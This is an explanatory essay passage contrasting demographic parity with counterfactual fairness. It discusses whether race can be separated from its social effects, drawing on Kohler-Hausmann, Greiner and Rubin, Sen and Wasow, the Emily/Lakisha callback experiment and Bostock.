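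Silva was responding to Rosenblatt's *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022). Demographic parity requires only that each group receives each decision at the same rate. Rosenblatt argues that every counterfactually fair rule satisfies parity, and that a trivial change makes any rule that satisfies parity counterfactually fair. If the two were equivalent, testers could compare approval rates without a causal model.

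The loan system that approved 50 women and 50 men shows how parity and counterfactual fairness still differ. It satisfied parity but changed its decision in 40 of 100 pairs. If each pair represents the same applicant as a woman and as a man, and nothing else in the file depends on sex, then 40 applicants would have received a different decision had their sex been different. Parity can't detect this because it compares approval rates without matching individual men to individual women. Silva calls parity a group standard and counterfactual fairness an individual one, and shows that a rule that satisfies parity can easily be counterfactually unfair once someone specifies how the individuals correspond.

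### Is there a race apart from its effects?

Some critics reject the idea of changing race and working out the effects. In a 2019 article, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that it mistakes the signs of race for race itself. The article's title refers to a television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy goes out in New York disguised as a white man. His skin colour and manner change, and people treat him differently. But Kohler-Hausmann argued that if race is a social category, its social consequences are part of what the category is, rather than something that follows from skin colour.

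The philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann applied this argument to causal models of fairness in 2020. Such models contain a box for sex, with arrows to things like occupation and income. The arrows imply that sex is separate from its social effects, so an analyst could in principle change one and leave the rest alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argued that many of these supposed effects help constitute sex as a social status.

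Marriage is a simpler example of the distinction. The legal duties two married people have to each other are part of being married, not an effect of it. It would make little sense to measure the effect of marriage while holding all those duties at zero. If race is similar, a test that compares a Black and a white applicant with the same school, neighbourhood, accent and treatment by the police has removed much of what it was meant to study.

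Kohler-Hausmann also regards discrimination as a partly moral concept. On this view, a discriminatory decision is one that wrongfully acts on the social meaning of a group, and a difference in outcomes cannot establish that by itself. The arguments about Bostock fit this view fairly well. The comparison led to opposite results depending on whether the judges kept attraction or orientation fixed, and they had to look outside the comparison for a reason to choose.

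The criticism is less useful to someone who has to decide whether an employer would have interviewed a particular applicant. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that a researcher can change the signs of race and observe a different response, but objects to calling the result the effect of race.

In 2011 the legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin had already suggested studying something narrower, the effect of the race that a decision-maker perceives. A researcher can't change an applicant's race but can change what an employer believes it to be. Focusing on perception also helps researchers decide what to hold constant. They can hold the applicant's degree constant because it came before the employer saw the application. An interviewer's rating comes afterwards and may itself reflect the perceived race, so holding it constant could hide discrimination.

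The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow agreed in 2016 that race is socially constructed, but described it as a bundle of separable elements that might include skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and name. Researchers can't change the whole bundle, but they can change some elements, or compare people of the same race who differ in one of them. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger points out that most discrimination experiments change only a signal of race. These experiments therefore don't depend on whether anyone could manipulate race itself.

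These replies justify the experiments, but they don't remove the need for a theory of race. Someone still has to decide which elements belong in the bundle and which signals indicate race. If employers associate a neighbourhood with both poverty and Black residents, estimating the neighbourhood's causal effect doesn't determine whether it counts as part of race.

### From Emily to Lakisha

When researchers sent out CVs under names such as Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington, employers called back fewer of the applicants with Black names. Because the applicants were invented, the experiment didn't change anyone's race.

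| View | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Kusner and colleagues | One possible effect of race, while keeping others such as education |
| Greiner and Rubin | The race that the employer perceived |
| Sen and Wasow | One element of race, the name |
| Weinberger | A signal of race |
| Hu and Kohler-Hausmann | A sign that matters because of the social category behind it |

The researchers dropped Jerome, a distinctively Black name, because many people didn't recognise it as one. If an employer doesn't associate Jerome with Black people, using it doesn't change the race the employer perceives, so a null result would be weak evidence of how the employer treats applicants it believes to be Black. Weinberger would consider the name a failed signal, while Sen and Wasow could still consider the naming pattern an element of race, whether or not the employer knows about it.

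An employer might also read the name Lakisha as a sign of poverty. A tester could check by adding white names that are common in poor families. If those names get as few calls, the employer may be rejecting everyone it thinks is poor, whatever their race. Gorsuch's opinion in *Bostock* suggests that this employer would have a defence under Title VII to a claim of intentional race discrimination, just as an employer who fires a woman for lateness doesn't discriminate by sex if it would have fired a late man too. The defence fails if the employer assumes poverty only when it sees a Black name, because a white applicant with the same background would have received a call. Kohler-Hausmann could add that the association between Black names and poverty is part of what race means to American employers, so separating the two doesn't make the decision innocent.

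The disagreement about what race is may not matter much for a rejected applicant called Lakisha. If the employer took her name as a sign that she was Black, and would have interviewed her under the name Emily, she has good evidence of discrimination on any of these views.

The disagreement matters more when changing the name makes no difference. Suppose an employer treats Emily and Lakisha alike but rejects every graduate of historically Black colleges. The employer passes a test that changes only the name, because the college stays on the CV. Under Kusner and colleagues' definition, the employer would generally fail if an applicant's race affects which college they attend. Sen and Wasow would treat the college as a separate element that needs its own test. A tester could substitute a college with similar courses and results, but would have to justify matching on those features.
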